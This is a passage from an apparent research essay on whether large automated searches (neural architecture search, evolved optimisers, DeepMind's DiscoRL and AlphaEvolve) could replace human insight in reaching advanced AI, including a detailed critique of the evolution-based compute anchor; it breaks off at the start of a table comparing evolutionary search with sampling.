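People disagree about whether a search like this replaces insight or only finishes work that people had mostly done. It passes the fixed-ideas test, because AdamW was already a known human idea. Skeptics reply that researchers had supplied most of the bits by inventing AdamW and choosing the functions and test tasks. Real and colleagues similarly argue that when a search assembles networks from expert-made parts, the parts bias the results towards what people already know, and designing a good search space takes up the time that the search was supposed to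 save researchers.

Both sides describe the same search correctly, and a forecast depends mainly on how far the missing ingredient is from what people already know. Prior knowledge helps only if the ingredient resembles known designs. A search that uses 99.9% of its tries on variations of known designs leaves 0.1% for everything else. If the ingredient is in that remainder, the search will need, on average, about 1,000 times as many tries (ten bits more) as one that ignored known designs.

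According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), prior knowledge simplifies a search but may keep it from finding building blocks that go beyond current human knowledge. A later survey with the same main title (2023) adds that a large space of primitive parts takes longer to search but may yield truly new architectures. It is therefore reasonable to expect search to find the missing pieces if advanced AI is only a few adjustments away from current systems. If it needs an idea unlike any current one, today's knowledge would probably help much less and might even misdirect the search.

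### Ingredients that help only at large scale

Testing candidates on small models goes wrong when the ingredient is a compute-dependent advance, one whose benefit appears only in large training runs. A function that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use to compare training methods makes the problem easy to see. Let f(C) be the factor by which a new design cuts the compute needed to match what the old design achieves with C FLOP. If f is 2, the new design needs half as much, and if f is below 1, it is worse than the old one. Suppose that

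f(C) = (C / 10²²)^0.2

At 10²⁶ FLOP, f is 6.3, a large gain. At 10²⁰ FLOP it is 0.4, so the new design needs 2.5 times as much compute as the old one. A search that scores its candidates at 10²⁰ FLOP rejects this design, and running the search longer doesn't help, because testing the design again at that scale gives the same result. Scoring at 10²⁶ FLOP would reveal the gain, but the budget of 10³⁰ FLOP would then cover only 10⁴ candidates instead of 10¹⁰.

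Some advances help more as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, increased its lead over the older LSTM as both used more compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that compute-dependent advances did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse.

The usual way to save compute is a funnel, which tests many candidates on small models and retests the best on larger ones. A developer could use half of 10³⁰ FLOP for 5 billion tests at 10²⁰ each, and the other half for 5,000 tests at 10²⁶. Only one candidate in a million gets to the large test. Many designs look good only on small models, and the larger tests screen them out. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), about a language model that loops through its layers, notes that many architectural ideas do well at one small scale and fail at larger ones.

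Chen and colleagues saw the same thing within single searches. Scores on the small tasks kept rising while results on tasks about 500 times larger began to fall, and in half of their 50 runs this happened early. Retesting the best programs on larger tasks catches such cases, but it cannot recover a design that did badly on the small tasks and so was never retested.

A better defence is to test at several sizes and look at the trend. In the example above, f rises from 0.16 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 0.4 at 10²⁰, so a developer would see the new design catching up and could predict that it overtakes the old one at 10²². Wang and colleagues use this approach with five compute budgets, and the four smaller ones together add only 44% to the compute used at the largest. They also fitted curves to two existing architectures and predicted the loss, a measure of the model's errors on unseen text, of runs up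 to about ten times larger than any they had fitted. Their predictions were within 0.5% of the actual loss.

This is good evidence that small runs can predict results one order of magnitude ahead. Going from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP means extrapolating across six, and Wang and colleagues predicted results for familiar architectures rather than candidates from a search. Their curves were also less accurate for models trained on far more text, relative to their size, than any in the fitted runs. Errors for those models reached 1.7%, but all eleven training settings they tried finished within 1% of the best, so the predictions could not have reliably ranked the settings. If an ingredient has no effect below some size, smaller runs contain no trend to extrapolate.

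### Something to score against

A search also needs tasks on which the ingredient makes a difference. Real and colleagues searched for programs that could imitate a small neural network. When they scored candidates on a single task, the search produced a program that had the right answer written in as fixed numbers and learned nothing. When they kept the same search program and operations but scored candidates on up to 100 tasks that each needed different numbers, the search had to produce a program that could learn, and it rediscovered the standard training method for neural networks.

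*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, says that an optimiser found on small tasks carries over to large language models only if those tasks capture the relevant features of large-scale training.

Language models are easy to score because any text supplies the next word to check a prediction against. Other abilities are harder to score. If the missing ingredient is what lets a system carry out a plan over months, a candidate that has it looks no better than the rest until somebody tests it on plans that take months. For a model the size of the one in Cotra's video-game example, which uses 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, a thousand one-hour trials take 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and a thousand one-month trials take 2.6 × 10²⁰. With the same compute, the search can therefore run only about 1/720 as many month-long trials, a loss of 9.5 bits. Somebody also has to build a simulated world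 in which months of activity have realistic consequences.

Without an automatic score, people have to judge the candidates. If a person spends one hour on each, judging 10¹⁰ candidates would take about 5 million working years, and more compute would not shorten that.

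## Evolution as evidence that search can produce intelligence

Natural selection is the only search known to have produced human-level intelligence. Genes vary at random, animals that leave more offspring pass on more of their genes, and nobody proposes the designs or judges them. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) discusses an argument that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers based on this fact. Both concluded that people could probably create human-level AI within this century. Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

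Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of the argument. In one, evolution's success shows that the problem isn't terribly hard, so engineers will probably solve it somehow. This relies on optimism about engineers, which has to come from somewhere other than evolution. In the other, developers rerun the search on computers and hardly need any insight. Forecasters who want compute to substitute for a missing idea need the version with the rerun, which has four premises:

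1. Natural selection, a search without insight, produced human intelligence.
2. Researchers can estimate how much compute this took.
3. Evolution on Earth was not extraordinarily lucky, so a search of the same size would probably succeed again.
4. Developers could set up a search that is at least as efficient as evolution was.

If all four are true, developers need at most as much compute as evolution used, because they could always fall back on the search. They may well find a method that needs less.

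### How much computing evolution did

Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP depends mostly on how common small animals are. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to the time when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. She estimated a nematode's computing speed from a well-studied species with about 7,500 synapses. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive today, and together they perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. All the people alive today perform nearly as much, 7 × 10²⁴, but there were few or no people for most of the past. Tiny animals have probably always been about as numerous as they are now, so the average creature in her calculation is a worm.

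Shulman and Bostrom instead started from insects. They assigned a fruit fly's 10⁵ neurons to each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects and multiplied by ten to account for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. If simulating a neuron takes 1,000 FLOP per second, as in very simple models, the total is 10²⁸ FLOP per second, a thousand times Cotra's figure. Simulating a billion years would take about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP. A model that reproduces the electrical behaviour of real neurons would need about a thousand times more.

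The researcher Ege Erdil estimated evolution's compute from energy rather than by counting animals. According to Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, he started from the Earth's energy budget, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, and the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. After reductions for the inefficiency of real systems and for energy that plays no part in evolution, he arrived at 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of actual brains and bodies and got between 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

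These estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, largely because researchers disagree about how much computing a neuron does. All of them measure what happened on Earth, which Ahuja and Schmidt point out is different from how much compute people would need to get the same result by simulation.

### Why Cotra thought this much would be enough

Cotra gave a 90% probability that as much compute as the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, provided that developers had suitable data and environments. She compared AlphaStar with early animals as part of a broader argument that machine learning had already made substantial progress on object recognition and motor control, which natural selection strongly favoured, with vastly less compute than evolution used. Evolution was also wasteful, because the number of animals depends on how many an environment can feed, which is probably far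 more than an efficient search needs, and because luck often decided which animals survived. Hardly any experts have considered what a training run of this size could do. It would allow a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, so she doubted that anyone could be confident it would fail.

The comparison with machine learning is the best of these reasons, but it covers skills that models can practise with quick feedback. The evolution anchor assumes that developers need a different ability, such as learning new skills from little experience, and by 2020 machine learning had made much less progress on that. The point about experts is weaker. If nobody has thought about such a run, nobody should be sure it would fail, but that is no reason to expect it to succeed.

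Because evolution is wasteful, Cotra could have put her median well below 10⁴¹. She kept it there partly to cover things she might have missed, such as the precursors of neurons or the cost of simulating the DNA of animals with hardly any neurons, and she admitted this was a fudge. She allowed for a more efficient search by giving the distribution a long tail towards smaller amounts. Ahuja and Schmidt call 10⁴¹ a soft upper bound.

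### The cost of simulating a world

Developers who reran evolution would have to compute the animals' environment, including weather, food and predators, but Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP includes only nervous systems. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this objection in 2022. Ahuja and Schmidt report that he suggested the video game Minecraft and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere as reference points. Running the hardware for either one throughout animal evolution would add at most 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible next to Cotra's figure. But one copy of Minecraft supports only a few players, and rerunning evolution would require a world in which 10²¹ creatures can act at once.

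A reader of Sempere's essay roughly calculated how much environmental detail the compute budget allows. If simulating the environment may use about half as much compute as simulating the nervous systems, each 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface gets about 10¹² FLOP per second, roughly what a high-end graphics card delivers. The reader thought this was probably enough for detailed physics. Giving every nematode its own graphics card would raise the total compute by about seven orders of magnitude. The blogger Meandering Moose went further and proposed simulating every atom, because evolution works by changing molecules.

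| What the simulation computes | FLOP per second | FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Minecraft | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| One model of the atmosphere | 4 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| A graphics card for every 100 square metres of the Earth | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10⁴⁰ |
| A graphics card for every nematode | 10³² | 10⁴⁸ |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10⁴⁴ | 10⁶⁰ |

The last row assumes one FLOP per second for each atom, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is far too little.

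Sempere had doubts about dividing the world into squares, because animals move between squares and neighbouring computers would have to exchange data constantly to keep the world consistent. He also worried about how long the run would take, since a billion simulated years have to happen largely in order. The reader conceded that it might take decades even with enough compute.

Shulman and Bostrom answer the general worry by arguing that the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to copy nature. AI programs often learn in abstract worlds such as theorem provers or simple games, and a test of competence may need far fewer operations than a lifetime of brain activity. Cotra likewise expected running the environment to take much less computation than running the agent.

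This is plausible, but it changes the argument. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, and gave up. They noticed that any answer would no longer be based on what evolution took, only on speculation about what might be enough. Intelligence can evolve in a world with real chemistry, but nobody could get enough compute to simulate one. Developers may be able to simulate a much simpler world, but nobody knows whether intelligence would evolve there.

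### Whether evolution was lucky

Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, so their existence doesn't show that evolution usually produces intelligence. A developer who reran the search once would almost certainly fail. Shulman and Bostrom examine this observation selection effect under two rival principles.

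A coin toss shows how the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption differ. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in separate rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Someone wakes in one of the rooms knowing only this setup. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who exist, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, they should also favour possibilities in which more observers exist, so tails becomes 100 times as likely as heads.

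Accepting the Self-Indication Assumption would multiply the odds that intelligence evolves easily by something like 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom concede that many will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation of the world. The assumption also implies that anyone who thinks it even slightly possible that infinitely many observers like them exist should be certain that they do.

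Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence is no evidence of whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, so the details of the fossil record matter. Selection effects guarantee only that everything needed for human intelligence evolved once, so traits that evolved more than once are informative. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use independently. Crows and elephants also evolved impressive intelligence on separate branches. Getting from a primitive nervous system to a clever animal therefore seems fairly easy.

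That evidence is limited. All these animals inherited nervous systems, which evolved only once and may have required a lot of luck. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that doesn't extend to human-level reasoning, much as a chess program's methods don't extend beyond chess. No other species has reached human-level intelligence, though the first to do so may prevent others from following.

The timing of evolution helps limit how many very unlikely steps it could have gone through. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Among those who succeed, the easy locks open quickly, but the hard locks all take about equally long, whether they would normally need one hour or a hundred, and about the same amount of time is left at the end. Earth has roughly a billion habitable years left, so if evolution went through a series of very unlikely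 steps, they were probably about a billion years apart. With seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there can't have been hundreds of such steps, and that at most one fell within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

The physicist Brandon Carter, however, concluded from the same timeline that evolution probably takes much longer than this to produce intelligence in most cases, and that Earth was lucky. Intelligence took about 4 billion of the Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years, although nothing in biology ties the speed of evolution to the lifetime of a star. If evolution were usually much faster, we would expect to have appeared earlier.

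Any luck in Earth's evolution matters only if AI developers have to repeat it. They don't need to recreate the origin of life or the complex cell, but they do need something like the first neurons. Erdil estimated that selection effects raise the compute requirement by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁷ FLOP, according to Ahuja and Schmidt. He also argued that these effects would add nothing if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all evolved in the past ten million years. Shulman and Bostrom think the evolutionary argument survives the objection that Earth was lucky, and the evidence supports them as long as the luck came before nervous systems.

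### Writing down the search space

Jennifer Lin argued in a 2022 review of Cotra's forecast that developers also have to define which designs the search may generate, and to connect the simulated brains to bodies that can sense and act. Ahuja and Schmidt report that she didn't expect the environment to be an obstacle, because virtual reality was already good enough. She was more concerned about defining the space of designs. Feedback connections play a central role in brains, the rules for how activity changes from moment to moment seem more complicated than in artificial networks, and the wiring changes during life. Evolution searched a space that includes all these features, and nobody knows how to specify it.

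A search space must be wide enough to contain the missing ingredient, but if it is too wide, even a search using 10⁴⁴ FLOP may not find it. Lin suggested estimating the difficulty by defining a space that contains animal brains and calculating how much compute different methods would need to find the human brain in it, with brute-force search as the upper limit. She did not do the calculation, and Ahuja and Schmidt said they lacked the expertise.

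Kokotajlo told Lin that her critique was important but he disagreed with it. As he understood her, she thought it about 50% likely that the brain contains something a search of this size would miss. Cotra had said 10%, and he considered his own 5% generous given AI's progress and what is known about the brain. He suspected that they had different intuitions. Lin agreed, and said this is why the number deserves more research. Someone who thinks a great deal is missing has little reason to change their mind when they see compute estimates.

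The space of genomes is a search space that certainly contains human intelligence. But a genome makes a brain only through the chemistry of a growing embryo, and simulating chemistry is the case in the bottom row of the table. Cotra's estimate includes the activity of neurons but not the growth that turns genes into neurons, so developers would need a replacement for growth that takes little compute. She doubted that researchers could soon design an architecture as compact as the genome. To do so, they would have to learn how genes code for the brain or invent something equally good without knowing that.

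Her estimate also starts with the first neurons, when genomes had already been evolving for billions of years. Eric Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, argued that this earlier evolution organised the genome in a way that makes later evolution more effective. If he is right, developers who start at the first neurons need to supply something that evolution had already found by then, and the 10⁴¹ FLOP doesn't include the compute needed to find it.

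### Whether anyone would build AI this way

Developers may never run such a search even if it would work. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues that people will design the learning algorithm of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) themselves. He accepts automated searches that tune settings or layouts inside a human design, but rejects the scenario in which an outer search does most of the design work and produces a learning algorithm its developers don't understand.

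His evidence is partly historical. Engineers who wanted to build machines with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of simulated birds. He said in 2021 that people had invented every learning algorithm his readers had heard of. The later search by Chen and colleagues is only a partial exception because it started from a human design.

Byrnes also explains why the pattern should continue. Automated design works best for programs that run quickly enough for a search to test them millions of times and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier fits this description, but a learning algorithm can take weeks to run and relies on a few simple principles.

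Testing candidate designs is the main difficulty. People take years to build their knowledge of the world, and Byrnes expects that one full test of an early candidate would take weeks or months. Developers would look at each result, work out what had gone wrong and change the design themselves, rather than wait for an outer search to make one small change at a time. Any automatic search would supply only dozens of bits of information.

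Developers could test many candidates in parallel, as evolution did. If a lifetime of brain activity takes 10²⁴ FLOP, 10⁴¹ FLOP is enough to run 10¹⁷ lifetimes, which allows a blind search over about 56 bits. But evolution also improved its designs over successive generations, which have to run in sequence. At one month per generation, a century allows only 1,200 generations.

Byrnes adds that a learning algorithm found by such a search would run slowly, because neural networks consist mainly of matrix multiplications. If the algorithm inside the network needs to sort a list, it has to do so with matrix multiplications, which takes far more compute than ordinary sorting code. A person who knew that the algorithm needed sorting would write that code instead.

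He thinks the most likely exception is that a search might produce a system that already knows a great deal about the world and can keep learning without further help from the search. He doubts that training would produce both, because the more the system knows at the start, the less it gains from learning during the test.

None of this raises the estimate of how much compute a rerun of evolution would need. Byrnes expects people to find a shorter way, and if he is right, the evolution-based forecast is too late. His argument weakens the evolution anchor only if people don't think of the algorithm and have to rely on the search. They would then face the slow tests he describes, and having 10⁴¹ FLOP would not shorten a month-long test.

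### Making the search cheaper than evolution

Developers who ran the search could avoid much of what made evolution inefficient. Most natural selection had little to do with intelligence. Animals evolved better immune systems because their parasites were evolving too, and cells had to develop a way to use energy, while computers simply run on electricity. Shulman and Bostrom note that selection often worked against larger brains, which use more energy and take longer to mature, and that learning is of little use to an animal that will soon be eaten. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, whereas a program could learn to avoid them.

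Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much compute all this would save, and wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Under their higher estimate of evolution's compute, developers might need to save as many as 30. They doubted the savings would be large enough to make a rerun of evolution practical.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, is more optimistic. He imagines developers in 2020 with computers a trillion times faster than the real ones, so a very large project can use 10³⁵ FLOP. If they suspect that current networks lack some ingredient, they can try to evolve it. In a project he calls Crystal Nights, after a short story, they build a planet-sized virtual world and fill it with simple creatures that have many kinds of bodies and minds. The creatures' genomes consist of pieces of code that they exchange when they breed. By Cotra's estimate the project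 needs 10⁴¹ FLOP, a million times what is available, so the search has to be a million times as efficient as evolution.

Kokotajlo thinks that may be possible. Developers could start with large-brained land animals instead of worms, which he guesses would save one or two orders of magnitude. They could let big brains run without extra food, revive creatures that died, and let parents pass on some of what they had learned. They could raise the mutation rate, step in when a species got stuck, and stop arms races over traits like antler size. Above all, they could breed for intelligence directly, for instance with machines that give food to creatures that solve reasoning puzzles. People bred dogs from wolves much faster than wolves evolved in the wild. These other changes would have to save the remaining four or five orders of magnitude, but he gives no figures for them and notes that he is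 a philosopher, not an evolutionary biologist.

The choice of starting point may matter more than he suggests. Suppose developers simulate only the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, with a population of 100,000 whose brains all run at the human speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. This takes about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is within the budget before any other savings. The total is low because so few of our ancestors were alive during this period, whereas most of Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP comes from worms. But developers can only start there if they can already specify a working ape brain. If apes and humans share the missing ingredient, developers would have to build it in themselves.

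Breeding for intelligence similarly requires someone to invent puzzles that reward the right ability at every stage, including stages when the creatures can hardly do anything. Dog breeders worked with animals that already had the traits they wanted to some degree. A million-fold improvement is believable for a search that starts with a lot of good design, but much less so for one that starts from scratch.

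### The kind of bound that remains

The evolution argument supports an upper bound on the compute needed to find the missing ingredient, if two conditions hold. Developers must be able to define a search space that contains the ingredient, and a world that rewards creatures for having it and takes little enough compute to simulate. In that case, 10⁴¹ FLOP would probably be enough, or up to 10⁴⁷ if Earth was lucky, and a well-designed search might need far less. Buying compute doesn't meet either condition, so people still have to supply some of the ideas, though possibly much less than the ingredient itself.

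Biology supports the evolution anchor's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP, give or take several orders of magnitude, but Cotra's 90% also depends on her judgment that researchers could get a search of that size to work. Forecasters often treat the anchor as the point by which compute alone must succeed, and its biological origin makes that seem like a measurement. But someone who shares Lin's doubts can accept every number in the calculation and still think the search has only an even chance of success.

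## What automated searches for architectures and learning algorithms have found

Nobody has run a design search close to the size of evolution, but researchers have run many smaller ones for neural networks and learning rules. These are better evidence than evolution in one respect, because we know what people gave each search at the start and roughly how much compute it used.

### Architecture search and random choice

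In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, which made the approach popular. A small network, the controller, designed image classifiers layer by layer, choosing the number and size of each layer's filters and which earlier layers fed into it. The program trained each design on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures, and used its accuracy on pictures kept out of training to improve the controller. The best of the 12,800 designs got 3.65% of the test pictures wrong, about level with the best human designs of similar type. The search used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for 28 days, which comes to less than 10²² FLOP even if every chip ran at full speed.

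Esteban Real, who later worked on AutoML-Zero, and his colleagues used evolution instead of a controller in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018). They fixed the outline of the network and let the program design a cell that was repeated within it. The program changed one operation or connection at a time and discarded the oldest designs rather than the worst. After 20,000 designs and about a week on 450 GPUs, the search produced AmoebaNet. A scaled-up version reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger set of images. This was the highest accuracy reported at the time.

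Other researchers checked how much of this success came from the search. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar, in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), picked designs at random from the space that a leading method used. Random choice did slightly better than that method on a language task and nearly as well on CIFAR-10. Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci, in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2020), compared eight search methods with the average random design from each method's own space. Many barely beat that average, and the human-designed outline mattered more than the operations the search chose for the cells.

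Most of the designs' performance therefore came from how people defined the search space. If an average design from that space is nearly as good as the best one the search found, the search added little, however much compute it used.

Searches that started from a better human design found more. In *Primer* (2021), David So and colleagues at Google wrote the Transformer out in basic operations and used an evolutionary search to modify it, scoring each version by how well it predicted text after a fixed amount of training. Most of the gain came from squaring the output of ReLU, a simple function inside the network, and adding a small convolution to the attention layers. At 500 million parameters, the modified design needed about a quarter of the original's training compute, a gain of 0.6 OOMs, and the gain grew with scale. NVIDIA adopted one of these changes, the squared ReLU, in its Nemotron-4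 language models.

### Learning programs and optimisers

AutoML-Zero had a much wider search space, and its evolutionary search rediscovered the standard way of training a neural network. Its developers also ran the search directly on small CIFAR-10 problems, in which a program had to tell two kinds of picture apart. The best evolved program was right about 84% of the time, compared with 82% for a small hand-designed neural network. It multiplied inputs together, normalised its gradients (the signals used to adjust each parameter) and averaged its weights during training. When the developers gave the search very little training data, it added noise that worked much like dropout, a well-known way to keep networks from memorising examples. All of these techniques were already in use. The programs were also tiny, so although the results show that evolution can reach good ideas from basic operations,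 they don't show that the same search would work on larger systems.

Chen and colleagues, whose narrower search started from AdamW, named the optimiser that they found Lion. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of past gradients. Given the current gradient g, it computes

update = sign(0.9 m + 0.1 g)

new m = 0.99 m + 0.01 g

The optimizer Lion moves every parameter by the same small amount at each step, and only the direction depends on the gradients. It keeps one running average, while AdamW keeps two, so it needs less memory. The search that found Lion took the equivalent of about 3,000 days on one TPU, Google's AI chip. The researchers then removed lines that did little from the resulting program and simplified the rest by hand. They reported that Lion cut the compute for pre-training some image models by up to a factor of five, and that Google used it for a model that predicts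 clicks on search ads.

Lion is useful, but researchers already knew about both momentum and updates that use only the sign of the gradient. The search contributed the particular combination, including the two different averaging rates.

### A reinforcement-learning rule found by machine

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and changes its network according to an update rule. Most human-designed rules make the agent predict something, such as an action's value, which is the reward it will eventually lead to. The 2020 paper *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* used a search to choose both what the agent predicts and how it learns from the predictions. According to Gaspard's *GREMLIN* (2026), the search learned its rule on simple tasks such as grid worlds, and the rule then worked on Atari video games.

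Google DeepMind published a much larger version, DiscoRL, in *Nature*, in 2025. The rule is itself a neural network, the meta-network, which starts out random. As Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, explain, the discovery process works like this:

1. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns by following the shared rule.
2. The system estimates how well the agents are doing.
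3. It calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have made them do better, and makes that change.
4. After many rounds the developers freeze the rule and use it to train new agents in environments that played no part in the discovery.

Step 3 makes this search far more efficient than trying rules at random. Each round shows how to adjust the whole meta-network to improve it, whereas ranking candidates only shows which one is better. This is possible because the rule is a network whose parameters can be adjusted continuously, and because agents can start to improve while the rule is still poor.

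DeepMind discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of tasks, ProcGen and DMLab-30. It then added those collections to the training set and discovered Disco103. It tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games that were not used to discover either one. The rules beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks and were competitive on others. They also worked for agents with many more parameters than those used in discovery, and the rule improved as the number and variety of training environments grew.

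Gaspard reports that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's third-generation TPUs. Each core performs at most about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, so the run used no more than 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the compute used to train PaLM. This excludes any compute DeepMind used for earlier experiments.

People supplied the 103 environments, the overall form of the agent, and part of the rule. The agent still has a value estimate, and the rule computes its targets with established methods. But the agent also makes predictions whose meaning nobody specified in advance. Oh and colleagues found that the discovered rule used them to signal, for example, that a large reward was coming or how uncertain the agent's choices were about to become.

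Later tests of the rule have had more mixed results. Gaspard trained agents on six tasks, and DQN, a method that people designed about a decade earlier, beat Disco103 on four of them. The setting was hard for Disco103 because the agents were small, read the game's memory rather than its pictures, and trained for 4 million steps instead of the 200 million in DeepMind's tests. The results suggest that the rule's advantage is specific to the conditions in which DeepMind discovered it.

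In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested how the learning rule Disco103 uses the memory it carries from one update to the next. Luo multiplied all the rewards in Catch, a simple ball game, by a constant. With its memory working, the rule learned well for any multiplier from a thousandth to a thousand. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, the rule learned well only for multipliers from one to a thousand. The search had evidently found a way to use memory to cope with tiny rewards. An existing human-designed method rescales rewards, but in Luo's tests it helped a different algorithm only when the rewards were very large.

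Luo also found that agents with Disco103 seemed to recover much faster than agents with DQN when the controls in Catch were suddenly reversed because the two methods, which both learn partly from a store of past experience, had stores of different capacity. With equal capacity, DQN was slightly ahead, and its lead grew with a fresh store at the moment of the switch.

In his main experiment, Gaspard tried to do without the human-made games. He generated 16 games from random neural networks and discovered a new rule on them, using about 1/150 as many steps as Disco57's discovery took. On all 26 games he tested, agents trained with the new rule beat agents trained with the rule's random starting point. They still lost to DQN on most of the games, including all six that people had designed. A search can evidently learn something from automatically generated environments, but it is too early to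 say whether they could replace well-chosen ones.

### Language models as proposers

Design searches can now use language models to generate candidates. Random edits to code mostly produce broken programs. Language models are trained on a great deal of code and research, so their edits usually run and often make sense.

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, started this line of work. It asks a language model to improve short programs, scores the results automatically, and puts the best programs into later prompts. DeepMind used it to find new mathematical constructions. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports that finding one of them took 2,000,000 programs and $800 to $1,400 of cloud computing.

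DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) edits whole codebases. Its developers tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. Smith reports that it matched or beat the best known solution on about 75% of them and set a new record on about 20%. One record was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. People supplied the problem, a way to score solutions automatically and usually a starting program.

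Google has also used some of AlphaEvolve's results. According to its developers, a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. Another result sped up an operation in the training of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%. A 1% saving is about 0.004 OOMs. At the pace in Cotra's forecast, one OOM every 2.6 years, that brings any given level of effective compute forward by about four days. Many such savings would add up to more, but this one is tiny compared with what the substitution view requires.

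In *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, DeepMind researchers also used AlphaEvolve to design learning algorithms for games in which some information is hidden from players, such as poker. It produced a variant of an established method that repeatedly reduces a player's regret over past choices. The variant beat the best existing algorithms on the researchers' tests.

ASI-Arch, one of two systems from 2025 that propose architectures for language models, started from DeltaNet, an efficient alternative to the Transformer. In 1,773 experiments and 20,000 GPU-hours, it produced 106 designs that its developers counted as better than the best human designs of that type. A modern GPU does at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the search used less than 10²³ FLOP. The system rewrites the code of the attention layer. Language models check whether each idea is new before the system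 trains a model with it, and their grade for the design's quality is part of its fitness score. Its developers found that the winning designs relied more on established components than the losing ones did.

Genesys, from Junyan Cheng, Peter Clark and Kyle Richardson, gives language models the roles of proposer, reviewer and programmer. It produced 1,162 designs and trained the promising ones at increasing sizes, from 14 million to 350 million parameters. The best designs beat GPT-2 and Mamba2, an efficient human-designed alternative to the Transformer, on six of nine tests. These models are small by 2025 standards, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

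Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures*, retrained 97 ASI-Arch designs both as ordinary networks and as spiking networks, which send on-or-off pulses between units and can use much less energy. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with about 65% of pairs of designs coming out in the same order. This suggests that many of the improvements are specific to one setting, though it doesn't show that ASI-Arch's results were wrong, since Zhao and colleagues had changed the type of network.

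OpenArchEvo searches directly for spiking networks. Training every candidate would take too much compute, so it predicts performance from measurements of the untrained network and trains only designs that look promising or unusual. The search took about 132 GPU-days. In one of the resulting designs, NeuroGate, the level of spiking activity controls how the network updates its memory. NeuroGate scored 26.4 on a text-prediction test, against 27.5 for an ordinary DeltaNet (lower is better), and the researchers estimate that its arithmetic would use about 1/32 as much energy as that of a standard Transformer. People chose the network's outer structure and required its main calculations to use spikes.

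### Does the search do more than sampling?

When a language model proposes the programs in a search, the results depend on both the model's knowledge and the procedure that selects and edits the programs. Researchers can test what the procedure adds by comparing the search with a simpler method, in which they ask the model for many independent answers and keep the best one. Architecture search did poorly on the same kind of test.

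Developers had often compared evolutionary search with independent answers by giving both sides the same number of programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) showed why that is unfair. In an evolutionary search, each prompt contains the program to improve and some of its predecessors, so a new program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent answer. The team replayed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks and gave both sides the same number of tokens.

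| Task | Cost of one evolved program, in independent answers | Evolution's score relative to sampling, equal programs | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
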